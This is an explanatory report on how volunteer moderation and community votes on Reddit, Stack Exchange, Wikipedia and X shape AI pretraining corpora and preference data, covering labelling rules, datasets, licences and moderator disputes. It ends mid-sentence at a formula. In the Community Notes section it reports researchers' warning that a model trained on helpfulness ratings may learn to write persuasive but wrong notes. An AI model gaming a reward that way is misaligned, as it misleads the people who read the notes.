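# How the departure of volunteer moderators changes the data AI learns from

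## Volunteer moderators and the AI data drawn from their communities

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from text that people wrote for one another. Much of it comes from online communities such as the discussion site Reddit, the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, and Wikipedia. Unpaid members run these communities day to day and decide which posts stay up. On Reddit and Stack Exchange, they and other regular users also vote on which posts readers see first. When some of these volunteers stop work or leave over a dispute with the site's owner, the material that AI developers collect there may change.

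In an invented but ordinary thread on a baking forum, someone asks whether to throw away a sourdough starter that smells of nail polish remover. One reply explains that the smell means the starter is short of food, and advises feeding it more often. It scores 48. A second reply, "Mine did that, I binned it", scores 6. A third recommends a shop's starter kit, with a link, and a moderator removes it within the hour because the forum bans advertising.

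A developer can make two kinds of training data from the thread's text, ratings and moderation decision. The simpler way is to copy the page into a pretraining corpus, the large body of text from which a language model first learns to predict words. The developer can also make a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the preferred one. Here the question is the prompt, the two surviving replies are the responses, and the first is labelled as preferred because it scored higher. Neither kind of data includes the advertisement if the developer copied the page after the moderator acted. A snapshot, meaning a copy of a site's content at one moment, would still contain the advertisement if taken half an hour earlier.

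A score here means a post's upvotes minus its downvotes, though some datasets define it differently. Reddit's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024), the draft prospectus for its stock-market listing, states that every post and comment starts with one upvote and that voting is "completely anonymous". A developer therefore cannot tell from the score of 48 whether the voters were experienced bakers or passers-by. The kinds of people who vote can change without any fall in the number of votes, and a developer could not detect that change from the score alone.

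### How the two kinds of training work

In pretraining, software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, based on the preceding tokens. The training program then computes a loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If *p* was 0.5, the loss is about 0.7; if it was 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over sometimes trillions of tokens. The procedure doesn't mark sentences as true or well regarded. Text affects the model by being in the corpus, and by how often similar text appears there, so the selection of text matters a great deal. Moderators have already made their own selection before developers apply quality filters, which are rules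 or classifiers that decide which documents enter the corpus.

Preference training uses the pairs to train a preference model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, *r*. Developers commonly assume that response A beats response B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)). Equal numbers give one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the numbers so that these probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The developer can then have a language model write new responses, score them with the preference model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A preference model used this way is called a reward model. Some methods skip it and train the language model directly on the pairs. In both cases the labels determine what counts as better, but they don't record why a response was preferred. Readers may have upvoted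 the longer sourdough reply because it was correct, or because they saw it first.

### What moderators do and where their powers come from

A volunteer moderator is an unpaid member who can remove posts, ban users or close questions. On Reddit, volunteers moderate subreddits, which are forums on one topic with their own rules. In its filing, Reddit counted more than 100,000 active subreddits and said that volunteers enforce each subreddit's rules while the company maintains a content policy for the whole site.

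Moderators do more than remove posts. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, lists resolving conflicts and developing community norms alongside judging posts, and describes moderators adapting site-wide policies to local values. This work can change the data even when no post is removed. For example, the baking forum's ban on advertising presumably deters some people from posting advertisements, and no dataset records the posts they did not write.

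Reddit and Stack Exchange grant these powers differently, according to *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025), a study of the 2023 strike on Stack Exchange. On Reddit, existing moderators or company administrators appoint new moderators. Stack Exchange is a network of 173 question-and-answer sites, the largest of which is Stack Overflow, a site for programmers. Its members elect a small number of moderators who can act alone on complicated cases. Ordinary members with enough reputation, points earned largely through other people's votes, do much of the remaining moderation. As their reputation rises, they can flag and edit posts, and later close or delete them by consensus with others.

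On Stack Exchange, the people who write well-rated answers and the people who close poor questions overlap by design, so a site that loses long-standing members loses some of both groups. A Reddit moderator need not be a prolific or popular writer. Reddit can also put someone else in charge of a subreddit, though replacing the previous moderator's knowledge is harder than filling the role.

Reddit's chief operating officer, Jen Wong, doubts that the volunteers would accept a salary. Moderators "really like their independence from us", she said (Pringle, 2026, *Reddit's share price has taken a battering this year*). That is management's account of what moderators want, but it fits the disputes, which have been far more about control than pay.

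### What the unpaid work is worth

*Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022) gives the best-known estimate of the value of volunteer moderation, putting the work of Reddit's moderators at no less than 3.4 million dollars a year. Outsiders normally cannot see the logs of moderators' actions, so the researchers had to collect them subreddit by subreddit. They used logs from 84 subreddits that already published them through a bot. They also invited 400 randomly chosen subreddits, of which 36 agreed, and those moderators brought in six more. The 126 subreddits yielded over 800,000 actions by more than 900 human moderators.

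A log entry shows when an action ended but not how long it took. Li and colleagues therefore grouped consecutive actions no more than 60 seconds apart into streaks and counted the gaps between them as working time. For an isolated action, or the first in a streak, they used that moderator's median time for the same type of action. They then fitted a regression linking daily moderating time to publicly visible activity, especially the number of comments a moderator posts with the official moderator badge. Using this regression, they estimated that the 21,522 moderators active on the whole site together worked 466 hours a day in 2020. A second method, which reweighted the sample to resemble the full population, gave a range of 359 to 611 hours.

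The hourly rate came from UpWork, a marketplace for freelance labour, where the median American content moderator asked for $20. At that rate, 466 hours of work a day comes to $3.4 million a year, or 2.8% of Reddit's 2019 revenue. The total falls to $1.0 million at the median rate in the Philippines and rises to $4.4 million at the American mean.

All of these figures are lower bounds. The logs omit messages to and from users, arguments among moderators on other platforms, and the writing of moderation bots, and the estimate excludes private communities. The estimate of 466 hours per day is low, since it comes to about 78 seconds for each of the 21,522 people. Pringle found posts on Reddit's recruitment page asking for moderators who could give about three hours daily, which is far more, even though those communities are presumably busy.

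The effect of moderators leaving depends more on how the work is distributed among them than on the total amount of work. In the sample, the busiest tenth of moderators did 68% of the measured work, while the median moderator spent ten seconds a day. The number of departures could therefore greatly overstate or understate the work lost. The dollar figure is based on what a hired outsider would charge for the hours, and it excludes the value of the moderators' effect on the text and ratings that AI developers later use.

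### Exit, voice and loyalty

A governance dispute is a conflict between a platform's owner and its community over who decides the rules, the tools or the use of data. Researchers often describe such disputes using terms the economist Albert O. Hirschman introduced in 1970. People unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Their attachment to the organisation (loyalty) inclines them to try voice first. Wu and colleagues use these terms to explain the Stack Exchange strike. In their account, members had argued with the company for years, came to think that arguing achieved little, and organised once their loyalty had worn down. A threat to leave is effective only if members have a usable alternative. Without one, they may strike, an action Hirschman placed "on the border between voice and exit".

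How people leave affects the data. In a labour withdrawal, strikers stop moderating, voting or posting but keep their accounts and may come back, as many did after the 2023 Reddit protest. This may leave a gap of only some weeks in the record. A moderator who resigns gives up the powers of the role but may keep voting and writing as an ordinary member. In forced replacement, the company removes a moderator and installs another, so content removals continue under someone else's judgement. This fits Hirschman's scheme poorly because the company makes the choice. In migration, members move their activity to another site, where a developer may or may not collect it. An exodus is the loss of many moderators or active members in a dispute by any of these routes, and a single dispute can involve all of them.

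### Reddit's licences with Google and OpenAI

AI developers once copied most community text without paying for it, but Reddit now sells access to its archive. In a 2024 filing, Reddit said the archive held over one billion posts and 16 billion comments, and called it "a foundational part" of how many leading language models were trained. Reddit was preparing to sell shares, so it had an incentive to emphasize the archive's value, but two of the largest AI developers did sign contracts for access.

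Google's licensing deal with Reddit came first. Reuters' *Exclusive-Reddit in AI content licensing deal with Google, sources say* (2024) cited three people familiar with the agreement, which lets Google train its models on Reddit's content. Only one of them gave the price, about $60 million a year. Neither company disclosed the terms, according to Engadget's *Reddit is licensing its content to Google to help train its AI models*. Repetition has nonetheless made the figure seem more certain, and CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025) presents it as though it had been part of the announcement.

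The agreement with OpenAI followed in May 2024. It allows OpenAI to display Reddit content and train on it, and Fortune (2024) reported that the companies did not disclose the financial terms. The often-cited figure of $70 million a year comes from Search Engine Land's *OpenAI may pay Reddit $70M for licensing deal*, which subtracted Google's $60 million from the roughly $130 million that AI licences reportedly brought in, about 10% of Reddit's revenue. The estimate would be wrong if the Google figure were wrong or if the total included income from other licensees. Sherwood News' *Reddit bounces on report that it’s in talks with Google, OpenAI* gives $60 million each for Google and OpenAI.

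Reddit's own disclosures are firmer, but they give only combined totals for its customers. The company told investors that its data licensing contracts would bring in at least $203 million over two to three years, according to 404 Media's report on the public version of the filing. Sacra's *Reddit Becomes AI Training Data Provider* adds that Reddit signed those contracts in January 2024 and expected at least $66.4 million from them that year.

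If the terms ran from signing, they end between January 2026 and January 2027. Reddit announced no new licences with its results in the summer of 2026, and its shares fell 21% (The Straits Times, *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals*, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was 895 million dollars (EconoTimes, *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further*, 2026), of which 847 million came from advertising (Rijo, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, 2026), leaving about 48 million for everything else, including licences. Reddit is also trying to stop AI companies from taking its data without paying. *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026) reports that it will test showing its pages only to logged-in users, partly to prevent this scraping.

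Other undisclosed details of Reddit's data licensing matter more than the price for understanding how moderators affect models. Outsiders do not know whether the licensed feed includes scores, though Reddit's ordinary data interface has long supplied them and the paid one probably does too. They also do not know what a buyer must do when a moderator removes a comment after delivery, or whether Google and OpenAI use the material for pretraining, preference pairs or both.

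### From a dispute to a changed model

For a quarrel over moderation to alter an AI system, several things have to happen in order:

1. A governance dispute leads some moderators and active members to stop work, resign or move, or leads the company to replace them.
2. The people who remain or arrive vote, remove posts and write differently from those who left.
3. Later snapshots of the site contain different text and different scores as a result.
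4. The developer's quality filters and its rules for building preference pairs let the difference through.
5. A model trained on that data behaves differently from one trained on the older data.

Researchers can observe much of the first two steps from outside. The fourth depends on choices that developers mostly keep private, and the fifth requires comparing trained models, so for particular disputes the later steps rest largely on inference. The chain can also break early. If half the voters leave the baking forum, but they had the same tastes as the half who stay, the scores of 48 and 6 fall to roughly 24 and 3 and the preference pair stays the same. The label flips only if the remaining voters would rather read about the starter in the bin.

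## How community votes become preference data

Before training a preference model on a thread's scores, a developer must decide which answers to compare and which counts as better. Different teams have used different rules, and these rules determine whether a change in voting affects the model.

### From a thread to a trained model

Suppose that a question on Stack Exchange has two answers. One has 30 upvotes, and the person who asked the question has marked it as accepted. The other has 7 upvotes. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, work from the AI company Anthropic, turned threads like this into training data as follows:

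1. Collect the question and its answers from a public copy of the site.
2. Score each answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, and add 1 if the questioner accepted it. An answer with negative votes scores −1.
3. Sample two answers with different scores, and skip the question if there are none.
4. Label the higher-scoring answer as the better one.
5. Train a model to give the better answer a higher number than the worse one.

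The accepted answer scores 6, because log₂ 31 is about 4.95, which rounds to 5, and acceptance adds 1. The other answer scores 3, because log₂ 8 is exactly 3. The logarithm compresses large vote counts, so all unaccepted answers with 22 to 44 upvotes score 5, and no two of them can form a pair. But an answer with one upvote can form a pair with an answer that has none. Acceptance is one person's decision, but it adds about as much as doubling the votes.

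Step 5 usually relies on the win-probability formula introduced above, the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. With the prompt x included, it reads:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(x, A) − *r*(x, B)))

Here *r*(x, A) is the preference model's score for A as a response to x, and e is about 2.718. Equivalently, each answer has a strength of e^*r*, and A's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding 10 to both doesn't change A's chance of winning.

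Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, averaged over all the pairs:

L = −log P(better beats worse) = log(1 + e^(*r*(x, worse) − *r*(x, better)))

The loss uses the natural logarithm. If the model gives both answers the same number, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the better answer's number is 2 higher and rises to 2.13 if it is 2 lower. The strength of the correction is 1 − P, so the correction is about seven times as strong when the better answer's number is 2 lower as when it is 2 higher.

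The loss has no term for the size of the vote or for who voted. Once labelled, a pair split 30 to 7 counts as much as one split 8 to 7. If the more detailed answer wins in 70% of otherwise similar pairs, the best-fitting score gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 in its favour. If different raters brought that share below 50%, the gap would change sign, even if the answers stayed the same.

### Rules for choosing and labelling pairs

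Askell and colleagues made 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange and 1.1 million from Reddit. For Reddit, they paired comment chains that differed only in the last comment and labelled the chain whose last comment had more upvotes as better. They also made 1.4 million pairs from Wikipedia without using votes. Wikipedia publishes the full edit history of every page, and editors often leave a note when they undo "suspected vandalism". The researchers took each affected section before and after such an edit and labelled the restored version as better, so these labels come directly from editors' work to keep the site clean.

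Comparing Reddit comments by score alone favours those posted early, since more people see them. Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues at Stanford tried to correct for this in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which has 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits. They accepted a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was posted no earlier than the lower-scoring one. A late comment that overtakes an early one presumably does so for some reason other than exposure. (One line of the documentation states the condition backwards, but the explanation and the recorded time differences match the version given here.) In the sourdough thread, the 48-point reply and the 6-point reply, "Mine did that, I binned it", would form a pair only if the 6-point reply was posted first or at the same time.

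The timing rule does not remove every advantage of early votes. Reddit displays scores, and the SHP documentation cites earlier research showing that a high score attracts further upvotes. A comment that a few regulars upvote in its first minutes may go on to receive upvotes from people who would not otherwise have chosen it.

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Fudan University and Alibaba's language model team, Qwen, is the largest published effort of this kind. The researchers collected threads from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora, and sampled two responses with different net votes from each thread. On Stack Exchange, they counted the questioner's acceptance of an answer as one more upvote.

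The same votes can produce different labels depending on the rule, as the table shows for four invented pairs. Reddit has no accepted answers, so the SHP column ignores acceptance.

| First answer and second answer | Askell and colleagues, Stack Exchange rule | Wang and colleagues | SHP, from Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 upvotes and accepted; 7 upvotes | First is better (6 to 3) | First is better (31 to 7) | First is better, unless it appeared earlier |
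| 5 upvotes and accepted; 7 upvotes | First is better (4 to 3) | Second is better (7 to 6) | Second is better, unless it appeared earlier |
| 30 upvotes; 24 upvotes | No pair (5 to 5) | First is better | First is better, unless it appeared earlier |
| 2 upvotes; 3 more downvotes than upvotes | First is better (2 to −1) | First is better | No pair |

SHP has no pair in the last row because the dataset includes only comments with a score of at least 2, counting the one point each Reddit comment starts with.

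Researchers disagree about whether pairs with close scores are worth using. The SHP documentation recommends training on pairs in which one comment has at least twice the score of the other. On a cooking subreddit, this gave higher accuracy from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues sorted Stack Exchange pairs by the difference in votes and concluded that the size of the gap hardly mattered, though their results are more mixed. The model trained on pairs one or two votes apart had 79.9% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of preference models, compared with 84% to 86% for models trained on wider gaps. On another test, RM-Bench, the model trained on the narrowest gaps did best.

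One answer often beats another by only a few votes. Wang and colleagues found that most Stack Exchange answers have fewer than ten upvotes and many have none, so a handful of regular voters could decide a large share of the labels.

### How well vote-trained models judge other text

Askell and colleagues used forum votes in a middle stage of training. They took ordinary language models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained them on the forum and Wikipedia pairs, and then trained them further on small sets of pairs for particular tasks. These tasks included choosing the better summary of a text, picking the most sensible continuation of a described event and making moral judgements.

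With 500 task-specific pairs, the middle stage clearly improved models larger than about one billion parameters but did not help the smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped the larger models, but less. The larger models therefore learned something from forum votes and reverted vandalism that also helped on tasks that had little in common with either.

A rather coarse sense of good and bad carried over to the later tasks. When the researchers split each comparison into two separate judgements, one calling the winner good and one calling the loser bad, accuracy on those tasks rose by about 5 percentage points with 500 task-specific pairs and by 2 points with 5,000. The researchers suspected that a model trained on the full ranking must later unlearn the parts that don't fit the new task.

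In one experiment, researchers gave 676 meaningless symbols an arbitrary ranking, trained models on scrambled versions of it, and then taught them the original. The more scrambled the first ranking was, the more examples a model needed to learn the original. Past a certain point, the early training was worse than none. The experiment is artificial, but it suggests that training on votes can harm a model if the voters' preferences differ enough from those the developer wants.

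Wang and colleagues trained copies of the same seven-billion-parameter model on 800,000 preference pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora. The model trained on Stack Exchange scored highest on all five benchmarks. On RewardBench, it scored 84.4%, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. The scores were closer together on a test of predicting which chatbot answers people had preferred, at 62.8% for Stack Exchange, 55.1% for Reddit and 60.2% for Quora, where guessing would give 50%.

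Training on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics site alone worked almost as well as training on pairs from the whole network. Wang and colleagues inferred that preferences carry over from one subject to another. But the SHP documentation warns that on Reddit, a model trained on cooking threads does poorly on threads about cars. The difference may be because Stack Exchange sites share a reputation system and a common idea of a good answer, while each subreddit has its own rules and moderators. Neither team tested this explanation, and they used different models and tests.

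For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues kept only Stack Exchange and built about 15 million pairs, which they used to train models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. More data and larger models helped with some kinds of judgement but not others:

- On tests of spotting planted errors or answers that missed the point, models of every size improved steadily as they saw more pairs.
- On mathematics, programming and other questions with checkable answers, only the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout. The smallest model did not improve on any of these tests.
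- On tests of what people or an AI judge happened to prefer, more pairs brought no lasting improvement, and sometimes results got worse.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the last result to style. Early in training, a model relied heavily on length, picking the winner 82% of the time when the longer answer had won but only 57% of the time when the shorter one had. Further training narrowed this gap, and as the model's preference for long answers weakened, its scores fell on the tests that reward them. Adding more votes from one community does not necessarily bring a model closer to the preferences of people outside it.

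Votes can also affect what a language model writes when a developer uses the preference model as a reward model. Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) did this at Google with SHP in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their reward model matched the Reddit label on 83.2% of test pairs. They used it to train a version of Google's PaLM 2 language model. A larger PaLM 2 model, used as a judge, picked the trained model's answers over a baseline's 63% of the time.

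Wang and colleagues also tried their vote-trained model in Alibaba's internal training process. They trained it further on the company's own preference data, then used it to train QwQ-32B, an Alibaba language model. QwQ-32B scored between 1.1 and 7.9 points higher on five internal tests than it did with a reward model trained without the forum votes, with the largest gain in programming. The comparison shows that forum votes added something the company's own data lacked, but not how the result would differ if other people had cast the votes.

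### What moderators leave out of the pairs

A removed answer normally drops out of the pairs, so moderation can remove useful examples from the training data. Suppose the moderator of the baking forum had left the advertisement up, and readers had voted it down to −3. Under the Stack Exchange rule of Askell and colleagues, the advertisement could have been the worse half of a pair with either of the other replies, and each pair would have trained the model to rank advertisements lower. Under the SHP rule, leaving it up would have made no difference, because its score was below 2.

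*Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (Rosset, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of gap in a small preference model trained at Microsoft on Stack Exchange upvotes. The researchers tested how well the model could pick out a question's top-voted answer from among about 40 answers to related questions. It scored 31.2 on a scale where 100 means the top-voted answer always ranked first and 50 means it always ranked second. They pointed out that Stack Exchange threads rarely contain off-topic answers, so the model had not been trained on examples where an off-topic answer lost. When they added pairs that ranked an answer to the question above an answer to a different question, the score rose to 64.3.

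The researchers did not study why off-topic answers are so rare, but removing them is part of what moderators and high-reputation members do. The model trained on votes alone agreed with human judges on only 38.3% of pairs of chatbot-written answers, which is worse than guessing, and adding the off-topic pairs lowered this to 34.2%. Agreement reached 66.8% only after the researchers added several kinds of pairs containing AI-written answers.

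When a Wikipedia editor undoes vandalism, the vandalised version stays in the public edit history, so developers can use it as the worse half of a preference pair. Posts removed from Reddit and Stack Exchange are normally unavailable for this kind of comparison.

Losing moderators could therefore make preference data better or worse. More bad answers would stay up. If the remaining members voted them down, some recipes would gain useful examples of losing answers. The data would get worse if members upvoted them, and stay much the same if nobody voted. None of these studies compared pairs from before and after a change of moderators.

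Moderation also affects which communities developers choose. SHP draws on subreddits its developers considered well moderated, and Askell and colleagues used a list of subreddits they believed had the best data. Four appear on both lists: AskHistorians, askscience, changemyview and explainlikeimfive. A dispute in one of these could therefore matter more to AI developers than its size suggests.

SHP also leaves out comments by moderators and by deleted accounts. Moderators therefore influence the dataset through what they remove and encourage, but not through their own answers. If a long-standing member deletes an account in protest, a dataset built later under the same rule loses all of that person's answers, even those written years before the dispute.

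A filtering experiment by Wang and colleagues is the best sign that stricter moderation yields better pairs. They used an existing reward model to discard pairs in which it disagreed with the voters. This raised the RewardBench result from 69.0% to 85.4% for Quora, but only from 84.4% to 84.9% for Stack Exchange. The researchers attribute the difference to Stack Exchange's stricter quality control. They also suspect that moderation explains why the site has so few very short answers. Both explanations are plausible, but the two sites also differ in their subjects and voters.

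They then trained a model only on the Stack Exchange pairs where the reward model's scores most strongly contradicted the votes. This model scored 15.8% on RewardBench, so its preferences were nearly the opposite of those the benchmark counts as correct. Votes on a single forum evidently reflect conflicting preferences, and the balance between them determines what a model learns.

### Volunteer ratings as a reward on X

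The social network X comes closest to training AI on volunteers' judgements as they arrive. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. These contributors cannot remove posts or ban users, so they resemble voters more than moderators, but their ratings decide which notes the public sees.

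X does not simply count the ratings. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, a paper whose authors include X employees, give the core formula:

*r*_un = μ + *i*_u + *i*_n + *f*_u · *f*_n

Here *r*_un is the predicted rating of note n by user u, unlike the *r* in the Bradley-Terry model. The term μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *i*_u is how much more generous this user is than others. The product *f*_u · *f*_n represents viewpoint and is high when the note appeals to people who tend to rate as this user does. The note's helpfulness score is *i*_n. The algorithm fits all these values to the ratings at once and attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint, so a note needs support from people who usually disagree with each other to get a high *i*_n.

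In a simplified case, ratings run from 0 to 1, μ is 0.5, and there are two equally generous camps with *f*_u of +1 and −1. Both camps give one note an average of 0.8, so its *i*_n is 0.3. Another note averages 1.0 from the first camp and 0.2 from the second. Its *i*_n is only 0.1, and viewpoint accounts for the rest. If 80% of the raters belonged to the first camp, a plain average would put the divisive note ahead, at 0.84 to 0.80, but the helpfulness score would still be higher for the other note. The helpfulness score is therefore less sensitive than a Reddit score to which kinds of people vote, as long as enough of each kind remain.

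Li, De and colleagues proposed using this score to train AI note writers, which they called "reinforcement learning from community feedback". A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a draft. The system would combine these predictions into an expected *i*_n, and training would make drafts with a high expected *i*_n more likely. They warned that a model trained this way might learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong, or uniformly bland. They also worried that volunteers might lose interest once AI wrote most of the notes, which would shrink the group whose judgement the system depends on.

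By 2026 X was running a system like this. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that writes notes, built partly on a version of X's Grok model with extra training on Community Notes data. A second customised Grok model predicts whether raters will find a draft helpful, and the program discards drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. After the program submits a note, a simpler statistical model checks incoming ratings every minute and can withdraw the note after as few as three. In June 2026 the program wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed to the public, while using 22% of the volunteers' ratings.

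Those figures come from the team that runs the program. The team has published its code but says only that it trained the Grok writer using "inputs about what people previously found helpful". This could mean the reward that Li, De and colleagues proposed, or something simpler, such as imitating successful notes.

X also uses ratings without retraining a model. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a February 2026 feature in which Grok drafts a note, then revises it in response to volunteers' ratings and written suggestions.

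### Votes alongside other training signals

Forum votes are now one of several sources of feedback. Wang and colleagues write that developers increasingly check mathematics and code with fixed rules, and check factual claims by looking them up. In their view, reward models remain indispensable where nobody can write a rule for what is better, such as in creative writing. Adding more forum votes also helped their models least in these areas.

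Developers can also replace many human labels with AI ones. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a small language model on part of a set of human-labelled pairs and had it label the rest. They then gave more weight to the labels it was most confident about. With 20% of the human labels, this produced a better model than ordinary training on all of them. However, they used another reward model to judge the results and ran each experiment only once, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The small model also learned its preferences from human labels, so this method would rely on fewer human judgements and give each one more influence.

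Public vote datasets remain easy to obtain. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, a successor to SHP, has more than a million examples and draws on Stack Exchange as well as Reddit. Shen, Sharma and Qin observe in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, published by Apple, that developers often train reward models on the same few public preference datasets. An oddity in one popular dataset can therefore spread to many models.

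It is much harder to tell how far the largest developers rely on votes. The QwQ-32B experiment shows that Alibaba tested forum votes in its own training process, but not that a model it released depends on them. Google's SHP experiment studied cheaper training methods and does not show what went into Google's products. Google's and OpenAI's licences with Reddit do not show how far either company relies on votes.

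Every post in SHP dates from before 2023, and Askell and colleagues published in 2021, so neither dataset can reflect the 2023 disputes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. A developer with a current licence could build new preference pairs from votes cast since then.

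## How moderation and votes decide which text is used

Volunteers affect which text reaches the pretraining corpus. Moderators do this directly when they remove a post before a developer copies the site. Volunteers also have an indirect effect, because developers have used the votes and citations of a few communities to choose pages from the whole web.

### From a post to a corpus

Volunteers' decisions can affect a post at nearly every stage between publication and training:

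1. Someone publishes the post. On Reddit, AutoModerator, a program that applies rules written by each subreddit's moderators, may remove it at once.
2. Moderators review what is left and may remove a post minutes or days later. On Stack Exchange, closing a question stops new answers but leaves the page up, while deleting it takes the page down.
3. Members edit the text. On Stack Exchange and Wikipedia they can correct one another's work, and an ordinary copy of the page contains only the latest version. On Reddit, only the author can rewrite a post.
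4. Readers vote. Their votes set the order of the replies, which matters if a program copies only the top of a long thread.
5. An archive or a web crawler copies the page. Later removals, edits and votes do not change that copy.
6. The developer applies quality filters, some of which depend on votes that other people cast on other pages.

### Copies made before and after moderation

Pushshift was for years the main source of Reddit data for researchers. It collected posts and comments in real time, and *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) reports that it held 651 million posts and 5.6 billion comments by April 2019. Each record includes a score and the time at which Pushshift retrieved it. The retrieval time matters because copies made within seconds of posting include text that moderators will later reject, and their scores reflect almost no votes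 from readers.

Moderation still affects archives that copy posts in real time. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) explains that Pushshift caught posts that human moderators later removed, but not those that AutoModerator removed immediately. Such an archive reflects the rules that moderators have written down, but little of their case-by-case judgement. If the moderators of a subreddit resigned and left their AutoModerator rules running, the selection of posts in the archive might change little.

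In one sample of posts from advice subreddits, analysed in *reddit deletions 3*, Pushshift's longest delay in copying a post was 19 hours, and users had deleted 15% of their posts before Pushshift copied them. When the researcher checked Reddit much later, users had deleted 52% and moderators had removed 10%. If Pushshift copies a post after it has been taken down, the copy contains a placeholder instead of the text, "[deleted]" if the user took it down and "[removed]" if a moderator did. *Bottom-up Systems at Scale* (Bhattacharya, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) uses these placeholders to count removals across 107,006 subreddits. Its data contain 35 million comments and 700,000 moderator actions, or about one action for every 50 comments.

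That average hides very large differences between communities. According to *On TheoryOfReddit*, the share of posts that moderators removed from r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask others to judge their behaviour, rose from 14% to 47% and then to 78% in successive samples, the first from 2018. An early copy of that subreddit would therefore contain very different text from a late one.

Arctic Shift has largely taken over from Pushshift. Heitmann's *Arctic Shift* offers the data to researchers, moderators and the public as large downloads and through a search tool. Context7's *Arctic Shift*, an automatically generated summary of the project's documentation, describes a 36-hour delay that lets the archive record more accurate scores. By then, most voting on a typical post is probably over, and moderators have had time to act. According to the same summary, new monthly files usually appear within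 days of the end of the month. The archive is still usable despite Reddit's restrictions on access. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) used it to collect posts from as late as April 2026.

*Reddit Rehab* (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues, 2025) notes that Arctic Shift gets its data through Reddit's official interface and leaves out private subreddits. This exclusion matters when moderators make a subreddit private in protest. Moderators can also hide a subreddit's existing content. Archive Team, a volunteer group that preserves websites, recorded that some subreddits set their existing content to "removed" in mid-June 2023, which hid it from ordinary users but allowed moderators to restore it. A crawler that visited in those weeks would have missed years of discussion that an earlier archive would still contain.

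Stack Exchange has long published a data dump, usually every three months. The dump contains questions, answers, scores and edit histories, but not deleted posts. Closed questions stay in unless someone deletes them. The dump therefore reflects far more of the volunteers' work than a real-time archive does, including up to three months of closing, editing and voting on posts added since the previous dump. It would also show the effects of a strike more clearly, because bad questions that nobody deleted would appear in the next dump.

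### Link votes and WebText

Developers have also used Reddit votes to choose pages from elsewhere on the web. The best-known early case is WebText, the corpus OpenAI built for GPT-2, its 2019 language model. OpenAI collected the pages linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, the points a post earns from votes. It did not include the Reddit discussions about those pages.

This threshold was easy to meet because every Reddit post starts with one upvote, and a link needed only two more upvotes than downvotes from other users. Even so, when DVC, a maker of data-management software, applied a similar rule to posts it collected from r/AmItheAsshole, the number of posts fell from about 355,000 to 111,000.

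Unlike the label on a preference pair, a fixed karma minimum is sensitive to a fall in the number of votes even when tastes stay the same. A link that would once have received 3 karma may now receive 2, which excludes the page it points to from the corpus. Niche subjects would be affected most, because their links get few votes beyond the minimum. Moderators also affect which pages are included, since a link they remove within minutes has little chance of reaching the minimum.

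WebText is now mostly of historical interest. Later developers wanted far more text than Reddit users had linked to, so they used collections like WebText as examples of good writing and trained classifiers to find similar pages.

### The r/explainlikeimfive classifier

DataComp-LM, a project for comparing ways of choosing training data, is the clearest case of a single community's votes selecting text from the whole web. It starts with a pool of 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens, from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) cleaned the pool with simple rules, removed duplicates and ranked the remaining documents with a quality classifier.

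To train the classifier, they needed 200,000 positive examples and 200,000 negative ones. The negatives were random web pages. Half the positives came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of mostly AI-written instructions and answers. The other half came from r/explainlikeimfive, often shortened to ELI5, where people ask for simple explanations of complicated things. The researchers selected ELI5 threads as follows:

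- The question has a score of at least 0.
- The thread has at least three comments.
- The best comment has a score of at least 5.
- The training example consists of the question and its highest-scoring comment. If several comments tie, the longest one wins.

The classifier itself, fastText, is very simple. It assigns a list of numbers to each word and to each pair of neighbouring words, then averages these lists over the document. If x̄ is that average and *w* is a set of weights learned from the examples, the document's quality score amounts to

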